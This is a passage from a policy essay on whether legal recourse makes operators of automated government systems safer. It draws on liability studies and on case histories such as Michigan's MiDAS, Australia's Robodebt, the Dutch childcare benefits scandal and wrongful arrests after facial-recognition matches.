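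Troops also shared doctors, equipment and routines with patients who could sue. A doctor used to ordering a scan for a soldier's wife may well order the same scan for the soldier out of habit. If so, the 5% difference understates the effect in a hospital where nobody could sue. A vendor's other customers can provide the same protection when everyone uses one model.

### Prisoners' lawsuits after 1996

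The Prison Litigation Reform Act made it harder for prisoners to sue by requiring them to pay filing fees and to finish the prison's own grievance process first. Prisoners are more like the subjects of government AI because they cannot choose another prison, and the officials in charge of them may gain votes by being harsh.

In 1995, people in prisons and jails filed nearly 40,000 civil lawsuits in federal court, about a fifth of the courts' civil cases. *Inmate Litigation* (Schlanger, 2003), which used records of every federal case, found that filings had fallen 43% by 2001 although the number of people behind bars had risen 23%, a fall of about 54% per person held. Schlanger has since argued for repealing the Prison Litigation Reform Act, but the fall is too large to depend on how anyone interprets the data.

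Before the Act passed, prisoners succeeded in fewer than 15% of their cases. *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood* (Schlanger, 2014) shows that they later won and settled less often, lost outright more often, and tended to receive little when they won at trial. Filings per prisoner fell sharply and then levelled off. If the Act had mainly removed the frivolous lawsuits its supporters complained about, prisoners should have won a larger share of the remaining cases. Judges may also have become less sympathetic over these years, but the pattern suggests that the Act stopped good claims as well as bad ones.

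Schlanger also found that court orders governing how prisons and jails operate became far less common, though they did not disappear. *Court-Managed Policy Change* (2025) shows the same trend for healthcare, using 121 court-approved agreements that required changes to things like staffing, budgets and training. The agreements came from prison lawsuits that began between 1970 and 2022. The number in force peaked at about 44 in 1997 and then fell, most steeply for agreements that did not cover a whole state. Their average length fell from almost 19 years for agreements from the 1970s to almost seven for those from the 1990s. This decline in length began before the Act, so the Act cannot be its only cause.

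These figures describe lawsuits and court orders, and neither Schlanger's counts nor the study of healthcare agreements measures whether more prisoners were injured, fell ill or died because of the Act. *Inmate Litigation* uses interviews with dozens of people to discuss how lawsuits affect the running of prisons, but its observations about the Act's effect are only tentative. *Court-Managed Policy Change* analyses what the agreements required, which may differ from what prisons did. It also notes that there is less empirical research on litigation's role in prison healthcare than on the health effects of imprisonment.

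Older research gives mixed hints about what prisoners lost. A 1990 volume concluded that safety and services had generally improved when courts intervened. A 1977 study of four early agreements found that getting prisons to comply was a major struggle in all of them. If orders often went unenforced, losing them may have mattered less than the fall in numbers suggests. The loss of information may have mattered more, because roughly 17,000 fewer lawsuits a year reached the federal courts. Some of those complaints probably reached prison officials through the grievance process instead.

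The Act's effect on prison conditions is hard to isolate, partly because the politics that produced it could also have worsened prisons directly. The officials who faced the most prisoner lawsuits campaigned for the law, helped by a national shift to the right and toward toughness on crime. The Act also applied everywhere at once, so no state without it can serve as a comparison. Researchers could still compare states where filings fell sharply with states where they fell much less, or compare prisoners with immigration detainees, whom appeals courts have held the Act does not cover.

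### Aircraft makers freed from lawsuits

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 made flying safer by barring people from bringing product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. American manufacturers had faced lawsuits over planes built decades earlier. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites government figures showing that lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

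Both the maker and the pilot affect how safe a plane is. Suppose the maker pays 60% of the loss from a crash and the pilot's side bears 40%. A pilot who thinks only about money will then spend a dollar on safety only if it prevents more than $2.50 of loss. If the maker stops paying, the pilot will spend the dollar whenever it prevents more than $1 of loss, but the maker will have no financial reason to spend anything. Accidents could therefore rise or fall overall.

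Helland and Tabarrok used old planes to isolate the pilots' response. A manufacturer can do little about a plane's design when the plane turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from pilots and owners. Using registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003, they found that losing the right to sue reduced the yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 74 to 66 per 10,000 planes. The result was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law had passed, whose owners could anticipate the change. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared.

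Planes that had lost coverage also flew much less at night, when flying is more dangerous, and owners stopped using some of them altogether. Precautions were harder to study because the records covered only planes that had crashed. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at crashes that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, since bad weather should strike careful and careless pilots about equally. In those crashes, pilots without the right to sue were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gives the published estimate of the fall in accidents as 13.6% and attributes the fall largely to modest reductions in flying. The result survived several checks, though it is odd that the prospect of damages matters so much to someone who could die in the crash.

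The study provides little evidence on whether makers would build safer or more dangerous planes without liability, because they could still be sued over a new plane for 18 years. The people who lost the right to sue also had a good way to protect themselves, by flying less and more carefully.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) suggests that lawsuits had made flying more dangerous in another way. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews estimate that this cut sales of new small planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The true effect may be smaller, because the estimate assumes that lawsuits caused a collapse in sales that coincided with a severe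 recession. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to AI if fear of lawsuits made vendors charge so much for a better model that agencies kept using a worse one.

### Oil companies that could not pay

Before 2002, a small oil or gas company in Texas could cause more damage than it could pay for, then go bankrupt and leave others to pay the rest. Three-fifths of the state's operators earned less than about $251,000 a year. Texas then began to require operators to post a bond or buy insurance before they could renew their annual licence. The rule raised the share of the harm that firms could expect to pay for, without creating a new right to sue.

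The state regulator had assigned each firm a month for renewing its licence, so similar firms came under the rule up to 11 months apart. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this timing to estimate the rule's effect on production, and compared firms before and after the rule to assess environmental outcomes. The number of orphaned wells, those left without a solvent owner when firms went out of business, fell from about 16 a month to about three. Boomhower also found that rule violations fell by about 23% relative to the number of sites each firm operated.

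The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell among small firms and hardly changed among large ones. The theory predicts this difference, because a large firm already had enough money to lose. The difference also makes politics an unlikely explanation. A general crackdown on pollution in Texas should have affected large firms too, unless their records were already so good that they had little room to improve.

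Some of the improvement came from firms shutting down. In the first year of the rule, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The firms with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and larger firms with better ones took over much of their production. Insurers contributed to this shift by basing premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage.

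A similar requirement for small AI vendors could drive out careless ones even if the remaining vendors changed nothing. It could also drive out careful vendors too small to afford the insurance, leaving agencies with fewer companies to choose from.

### Which cases resemble AI used on third-party victims

| Change or difference in rule | Measure of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troops could not sue over care in military hospitals (Frakes and Gruber) | Spending, testing, deaths, readmissions | Spending 5% lower and testing 22% lower; no measurable harm |
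| Same rule, in childbirth (Frakes and Gruber) | Caesareans, patient outcomes | About 4% more caesareans; no measurable harm |
| Congress restricted prisoners' lawsuits in 1996 (Schlanger) | None; the data cover lawsuits | Filings 43% lower by 2001, then a lower success rate and far fewer court orders |
| Makers of small planes became immune after 18 years (Helland and Tabarrok) | Accidents | 11 to 14% fewer, as owners and pilots changed their behaviour |
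| Aircraft makers' liability costs rose sharply, 1976–1986 (Nelson and Drews) | Accident rate | 25 to 35% higher, because the fleet aged |
| Texas drillers had to post a bond or buy insurance from 2002 (Boomhower) | Orphaned wells, rule violations | Orphaned wells down from about 16 to 3 a month; violations down about 23% |

The Texas drillers are the best guide to small AI vendors. People who live near a leaking well usually did not choose the driller and cannot make the well safer, and drillers, like vendors, are private companies that keep what they save on precautions. Military hospitals are a better guide to government operators, since their doctors were public employees treating people who could not sue. But those doctors knew their patients, and the patients mattered to the employer, which is seldom true of an agency that scores welfare claims or scans faces. Prisoners are the most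 similar to AI's victims, but we have no figure for the effect on their safety. The aircraft studies are the least relevant to third-party victims, because most of the people at risk chose to fly and could change how they flew.

Texas already had rules for operating and closing wells, and a regulator that recorded violations, so insurers could base a driller's price on its record. A face-matching vendor has no comparable record unless someone counts its wrong matches, so an insurer would have little basis for pricing its bond.

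## Inquiries and court records: automated welfare fraud detection

Error counts exist for a few automated welfare systems because courts and official inquiries made agencies hand over their internal papers. A federal judge in Michigan had sworn testimony from officials, the consultants' advice and the vendor's contract. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, and then an anti-corruption investigation that heard more than 40 witnesses. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Records like these often show which officials had heard about the harm and carried on, and which had not heard about it.

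They are also an unrepresentative sample. All three systems failed badly enough to prompt an inquiry, and many of their victims could vote and, with effort, find a lawyer. A system used on people who can neither vote nor find a lawyer may never produce such records.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it ordered new software. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had found that it failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The new system, the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. The software company FAST Enterprises configured it, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project.

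The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS decided that a claimant had committed fraud. The system compared the wages employers reported with those claimants reported. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately committed fraud. It did the same if she ticked certain answers, even if she also said she had made a mistake. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded the money and could take it from her tax refunds and wages. The judge called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and it had no way to determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead the agency.

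Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May, and she did not respond. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount.

Many of the errors came from averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for ten weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other three. Her average is $1,000 a week, so she appears to have hidden $3,000. Averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals in one batch of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Trying the rule on one seasonal worker's records would have exposed the problem. Missing recourse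 is a weak explanation for skipping such an easy test, and haste or indifference fits better.

The well-known 93% error rate comes from an early review in which officials found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered 62,784 unappealed cases. Officials reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. They said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. These claimants would still have had to repay the excess, but would not have owed the penalty.

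If the two groups of cases were similar, involving an investigator roughly halved the error rate but still left it very high. Staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software.

Another 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, had gone through an appeal. An agency that relied on appeals to learn about its mistakes would have heard of only those cases.

But some people inside the agency saw the problem. Steven Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The record is unclear about which director he told, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. CSG had suggested that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions, but the tender document it helped write called for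 a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention".

Judges hearing appeals had begun to blame the software by the spring of 2014, but MiDAS continued to decide cases without human involvement for another 15 months. On 29 April, one judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and attributed it to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had truthfully reported that he quit his job, but MiDAS apparently never received the record. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes other rulings that traced errors to data lost from the old computer and faxes the new one could not read.

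The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped automatic decisions in August 2015 after her staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. She also faced outside pressure, as the press had criticised the system, the state's Auditor General had reported on it in June, and the United Auto Workers union and a legal centre had been suing in federal court since April. In September the US Department of Labor told Moffet-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. She replied that her staff could find no such limit in the rules.

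The union settled its lawsuit with the state in early 2017. Hector reported in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* that the state agreed to stop collecting the disputed debts and to make sure claimants hear of an accusation and have time to respond. The state also agreed to review the automated findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

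Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It admitted its mistake that September and gave the money back. He sued for damages on behalf of everyone in his position, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that he could seek them. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court had never clearly said this before, so the officials who designed MiDAS had little reason to expect that the state might have to pay damages.

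Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, because of a six-month deadline for suing. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). After fees, about $13.2 million remained, or roughly $4,100 per claimant. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, after what Bridge Michigan called a nearly nine-year legal battle.

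Michigan reversed fraud findings against nearly 40,000 people and refunded $20.8 million, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (Michigan Governor's Office, 2019). Divided equally among them, the settlement would come to $500 per person, in addition to refunds averaging about $520.

The Michigan agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), though some of that must have come from people who had cheated. The agency had a stronger reason to accuse too many people than the agency in the flagging example, because it could for a time profit from a false accusation. The legislature set aside the $20 million for the settlement, so the settlement may have barely affected the agency's own budget.

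The vendors paid very little. Cahoo and four other claimants sued FAST and CSG, and both replied that the agency had made the decisions. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that the evidence against both companies was enough to go to trial. He also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. But the plaintiffs had failed to get permission to sue on behalf of everyone accused. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, then ruled for the two remaining agency supervisors because the procedures at issue had not violated any clearly established law.

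FAST and CSG settled with the last four plaintiffs for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won. The payment was about 0.4% of what MiDAS cost. If 40,000 victims had each received the same $45,000, the total would have been $1.8 billion. A class that large would surely have settled for much less per person, but it would have given the vendors a far stronger reason to care about the next system they sold.

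### Robodebt

Robodebt made the same averaging mistake over a longer period. From 2015 the Australian government compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Where it had no better evidence, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year. A student who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lived on benefits until June would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government then demanded repayment, often through debt collectors. The method was a fixed rule and involved no machine learning.

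Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about income averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Hardly anyone on benefits had earnings steady enough for averaging to work. There is no error rate for Robodebt comparable to Michigan's 93%. The law did not allow the government to base a debt on averaging alone, so such debts were invalid even when the amount was correct.

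In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to go ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, from March 2026, finds that Mark Withnell, a Human Services official, intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he knew of the 2014 advice.

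People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In 2017 it ruled that a debt based on averaging was not enforceable. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted at the royal commission that she had never read the ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). More such decisions followed, and the royal commission concluded that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*).

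The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but decisions there were public. It instead accepted each defeat, which kept the public from learning how often it lost. It corrected that one person's debt and kept averaging everyone else's income. Claimants with a good case could therefore get their own debts corrected, but their success did almost nothing for other claimants.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began his own inquiry in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, intentionally misled him. In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that agencies finalise such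 drafts within three months or record why they did not. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier decisions and that senior officials receive them.

Australia had plenty of feedback channels, but officials ignored or obstructed them, and another complaints desk would have sent its reports to the same people. Not everyone in government knew about the problems, because some officials kept the bad news from others.

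Court action ended the scheme. Early in 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government cut the debt to zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her averaged debt had no legal basis. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the end of the whole scheme to 2020.

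Victims had filed a class action days before the government conceded the Amato case. The government settled the class action before trial and paid them about A$112 million in 2022, apart from refunds and cancelled debts. The public and even the victims learned little from the settlement about what officials knew. The victims' lawyers had not seen the internal documents that the royal commission later obtained, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* gives this as the reason for reopening the case. The inquiry's evidence helped the victims win another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first amount, which the court approved on 23 June 2026.

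About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, an average of A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. The scheme affected an estimated 450,000 people, and its total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. People who want their losses assessed individually will wait for payment until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

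Officials have faced few personal consequences. The anti-corruption investigators found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but decided the admissible evidence was too weak to prosecute them. They cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The judge who approved the settlement criticised officials for being "insulated and detached" from the effects of what they did.

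Politics and haste explain Robodebt's launch better than missing recourse does. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised the rush and how far officials went for ministers who wanted savings. Weak recourse better explains why the scheme lasted for years after the tribunal had ruled against it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

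Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system used machine learning. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, gave applications a risk score using a model trained on past claims. Officials investigated the applications with the highest scores, but were not given the reasons for those scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), argued that this made the selection discriminatory.

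A separate rule caused much of the harm. If parents had failed to pay part of their own share of the childcare bill, or could not produce a document, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Some families' cases did not come from the model, because investigators had stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. Officials also made the final decisions, under a rule that treated small mistakes much like fraud. For these reasons, it is hard to calculate an error rate for the model.

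Many of the parents went to court. But the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, held for years that the law required the authority to reclaim everything, and lower courts mostly followed. In October 2019 the Council changed its position and allowed smaller repayments in proportion to the mistake. It later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. The parents knew of the harm and some found lawyers, but they kept losing, so the authority had little reason to fear their lawsuits.

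In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families. The news organisations *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept reporting on the affair, and a few members of parliament kept demanding documents. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

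Every parent whom the state recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, so the minimum payments come to more than €1.2 billion. Many parents are claiming more for lost homes, jobs and health, and the government has been aiming to finish these cases by the end of 2027. The Dutch data protection regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but that money went from one part of the state to another.

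Politics can explain much of this too. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits, and parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The officials who designed the checks had a good idea that missing fraud would embarrass their minister more than wrongly accusing a claimant.

### What ended each system

| System | First known internal warning | First outside finding against it | What ended it | Compensation besides refunds |
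|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, automatic decisions 2013–2015 | Agency lawyer's advice, date unclear | Appeal judges, spring 2014 | Staff warnings to the director, with a lawsuit pending and criticism from auditors and the press | $20 million from the state; $180,000 from vendors |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Government lawyers' advice, 2014 | Tribunal, 2017 | A test case in the Federal Court | A$587 million |
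| Dutch childcare benefits, 2013–2020 | Lawyer's memo, March 2017 | Ombudsman, August 2017 | Press and parliament, helped by the highest court's change of position | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |

Robodebt is the only one of the three systems that a lawsuit clearly ended. In Michigan, litigation was one of several pressures, and the Dutch courts prolonged the harm before they helped to limit it. These cases complicate the claim that legal recourse makes systems safe, because all three groups of victims could appeal, yet each system ran for more than a year after an outside body had found fault with it.

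The appeals failed as a safety measure because each one dealt with a single person. A Michigan judge could cancel Kester's penalty but could not switch off MiDAS, and the Australian tribunal could cancel a debt without binding the department in the next case. The Amato case, by contrast, publicly threatened the rule itself, with a class action already under way. The effect of a legal challenge on safety seems to depend on whether a victim's success has consequences for the operator beyond that victim's case.

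Technical difficulty explains very little in Michigan or Australia. Any payroll clerk could have spotted the averaging error.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check and a French dispute

Amsterdam spent heavily on safety although it had little reason to fear lawsuits. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. A wrong flag would have led to an investigation rather than an automatic debt, so most people would have had little to sue over. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, reported in 2025 that the city had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on outside consultants.

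The designers chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. When tests showed that it still wrongly flagged migrants more often, the team reweighted the training data to correct this. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, and the council opposed the project.

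In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

Amsterdam's case is a counterexample to the idea that operators invest in safety only when victims can sue, but the circumstances were unusual. The childcare scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier, and the city's politicians knew what a discriminatory fraud model could do to them. The scandal may have substituted for lawsuits. If so, the protection depends on politicians remembering it and on voters caring about the victims. Stopping the model also did not make welfare checks fair, since the caseworkers who still do them have biases too.

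France's family benefits agency, by contrast, has kept its model. Each month the model scores the households the agency pays for the risk of overpayment, and investigators check those with high scores. Campaigners who obtained the code of earlier versions found that a low income and unemployment both raised the score. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using the model, and the case was still open in 2025. The organisations are challenging the model directly, so no individual claimant has to discover her own score and prove that it harmed her. But they are not asking for damages, so if they win, the agency will have to change the system but won't have to compensate the people it flagged.

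### Whether the payments changed later practice

The largest payments came too late to explain the first reforms. Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 and finished its review in 2017, five years before its highest court allowed damages. Australia stopped income averaging before it paid any compensation. The threat of having to pay may still have influenced these reforms, especially in Australia, where the class action began just before the government backed down.

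Some later evidence from Michigan suggests that lawsuits can lead to reform. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled another class action, over its treatment of claimants during the pandemic, it credited the case with inspiring reforms, including six more advocates to help people with appeals (*Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit*, 2025). The agency has an obvious interest in describing the settlement this way, but paying advocates to help people challenge its decisions is a real investment in safety. The need for a second class action also suggests that the agency had not learned enough from the first.

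The Australian government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's numbered recommendations, fully or in principle, according to its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It did not accept a separate proposal to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. The anti-corruption investigators were satisfied that new rules for budget proposals and for dealing with the Ombudsman should prevent the same misconduct. These reforms came from the inquiry, however, and preceded the larger settlement. In March 2026 the independent MP Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, was still calling for a law on automated government decisions, almost three years after the commission had told the government to consider one.

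The Dutch record is the most discouraging, because a bill of more than a billion euros for one agency did not lead another to check a similar system of its own. While the state was compensating victims of the childcare benefits scandal, its student finance agency was still using a risk profile to choose which students to check for grant fraud. The agency stopped in June 2023, after journalists reported that it was mostly accusing students from migrant families. That was two and a half years after the parliamentary report on childcare benefits. The government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 of the students.

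## A comparison: facial recognition by police and by immigration agents

American police and immigration agents both use facial recognition, but the people they misidentify have different legal recourse. Someone the police wrongly arrest can sue the officer and the city. Someone a federal agent wrongly detains can often bring a claim against the government but can rarely sue the agent, and the agency seldom pays out of its own budget. If recourse makes operators more careful, police are likely to check matches more thoroughly than immigration agents do.

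### How face matching works

Face-matching software turns a photograph into a set of numbers called a template and compares it with the templates of stored photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns either the faces that score above a threshold or the closest ones. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in a case about a wrongful arrest in Florida, explains that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. If the person in the new photograph isn't in the database, every match is wrong, whatever its score. Poor lighting, low resolution or a face turned away from the camera gives the software less to compare, which makes its scores less reliable. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more of the right ones.

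Bigger databases also contain more lookalikes. The database that many Florida police forces search held 38.5 million images in 2022. The databases behind Mobile Fortify hold more than 1.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If photographs of two different people matched once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of all the Florida images would return about 0.4 wrong faces on average, and a search of all the federal images would return 12. This error rate is hypothetical, and the app may search only some of the images each time. But a match threshold that works well enough for a state's police could be far too low for the federal government.

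### Detroit's settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because software had flagged his driving licence photo as a likely match for a thief on a watch store's security video. They held him for about thirty hours. He sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that the detective had left facts out of the warrant application, misleading the judge who approved the arrest, and that the city had no policy on face recognition. The city settled for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

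The police had put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, which seemed to confirm the match. Such a lineup adds very little evidence. When the software picks an innocent man, it does so because he looks like the culprit. The police then put his picture among pictures of people who look like him, and the witness will probably choose him because his face is closest to the one they remember. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that the police had in effect "used a computer to create a rigged lineup". The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a bad face match, and more than half involved a lineup like this.

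Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone because of a face recognition match alone, or because of a match followed by a lineup. They need independent evidence against a person before they can hold a lineup. According to the ACLU of Michigan, the city must also train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The audit could find errors that no victim has reported. A federal court can enforce these terms for four years, until 2028.

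The lawsuit took a long time to change anything. In February 2023, almost two years after Williams sued, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another bad match and lineup. She was visibly pregnant, unlike the person who committed the crime. The ACLU's list includes no wrongful arrests in Detroit after the settlement, but it is too early to conclude much from that, because these cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, arrested in June 2021, and the public did not learn of it until April 2026.

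A payment of $300,000 probably means little to a city the size of Detroit, so the rules seem more important than the money. Police settlements can add up, though. Chicago's mayor wants to borrow $480 million over two years to pay for them, according to a *Chicago Sun-Times* report quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*. Politicians will notice a sum like that, but the police department doesn't have to pay it from its own budget, which is the weakness Levinson identified in making governments pay.

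### Florida and Fargo

Robert Dillon, the man in the Florida case, is a crabber in Fort Myers. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon's complaint alleges an officer treated a match from grainy security footage as a near-certain identification. The officer knew the suspect was said to be a regular at the restaurant, and that a search of licence plate cameras had not found Dillon's vehicles in the area. He allegedly left both facts out of his warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

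The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that a match was only a lead. According to the complaint, the policy did not specify what other evidence officers needed before seeking a warrant, or how good the original photograph had to be. By July 2024, when the officer applied for the warrant, the press had reported at least six wrongful arrests elsewhere and several of the victims had sued, but those lawsuits had apparently not led Jacksonville Beach to write more specific rules. Dillon is asking for policy changes as well as damages, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*.

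The sheriff's office that helped with the search in Dillon's case also relied on a false facial recognition match to arrest Jalil Richardson, who lives in North Carolina, over a car theft in Jacksonville. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, changed their rules before anyone sued. Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee and says she has never been to Fargo, spent more than five months in custody after a face match linked her to bank fraud there. MPR News (2026) reported that the police first defended their safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, police chief Dave Zibolski apologised and announced limits on the technology. He had discovered that the match came from a neighbouring department's AI software, not the state database.

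The threat of a lawsuit may still have helped. Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that Lipps's lawyers were already gathering records for a possible claim before the apology. Press coverage was building at the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered more. Kramer also describes an email showing that six Fargo detectives heard of her arrest in July, nearly five months before the department says it knew. She stayed in jail even though those detectives could have checked the match.

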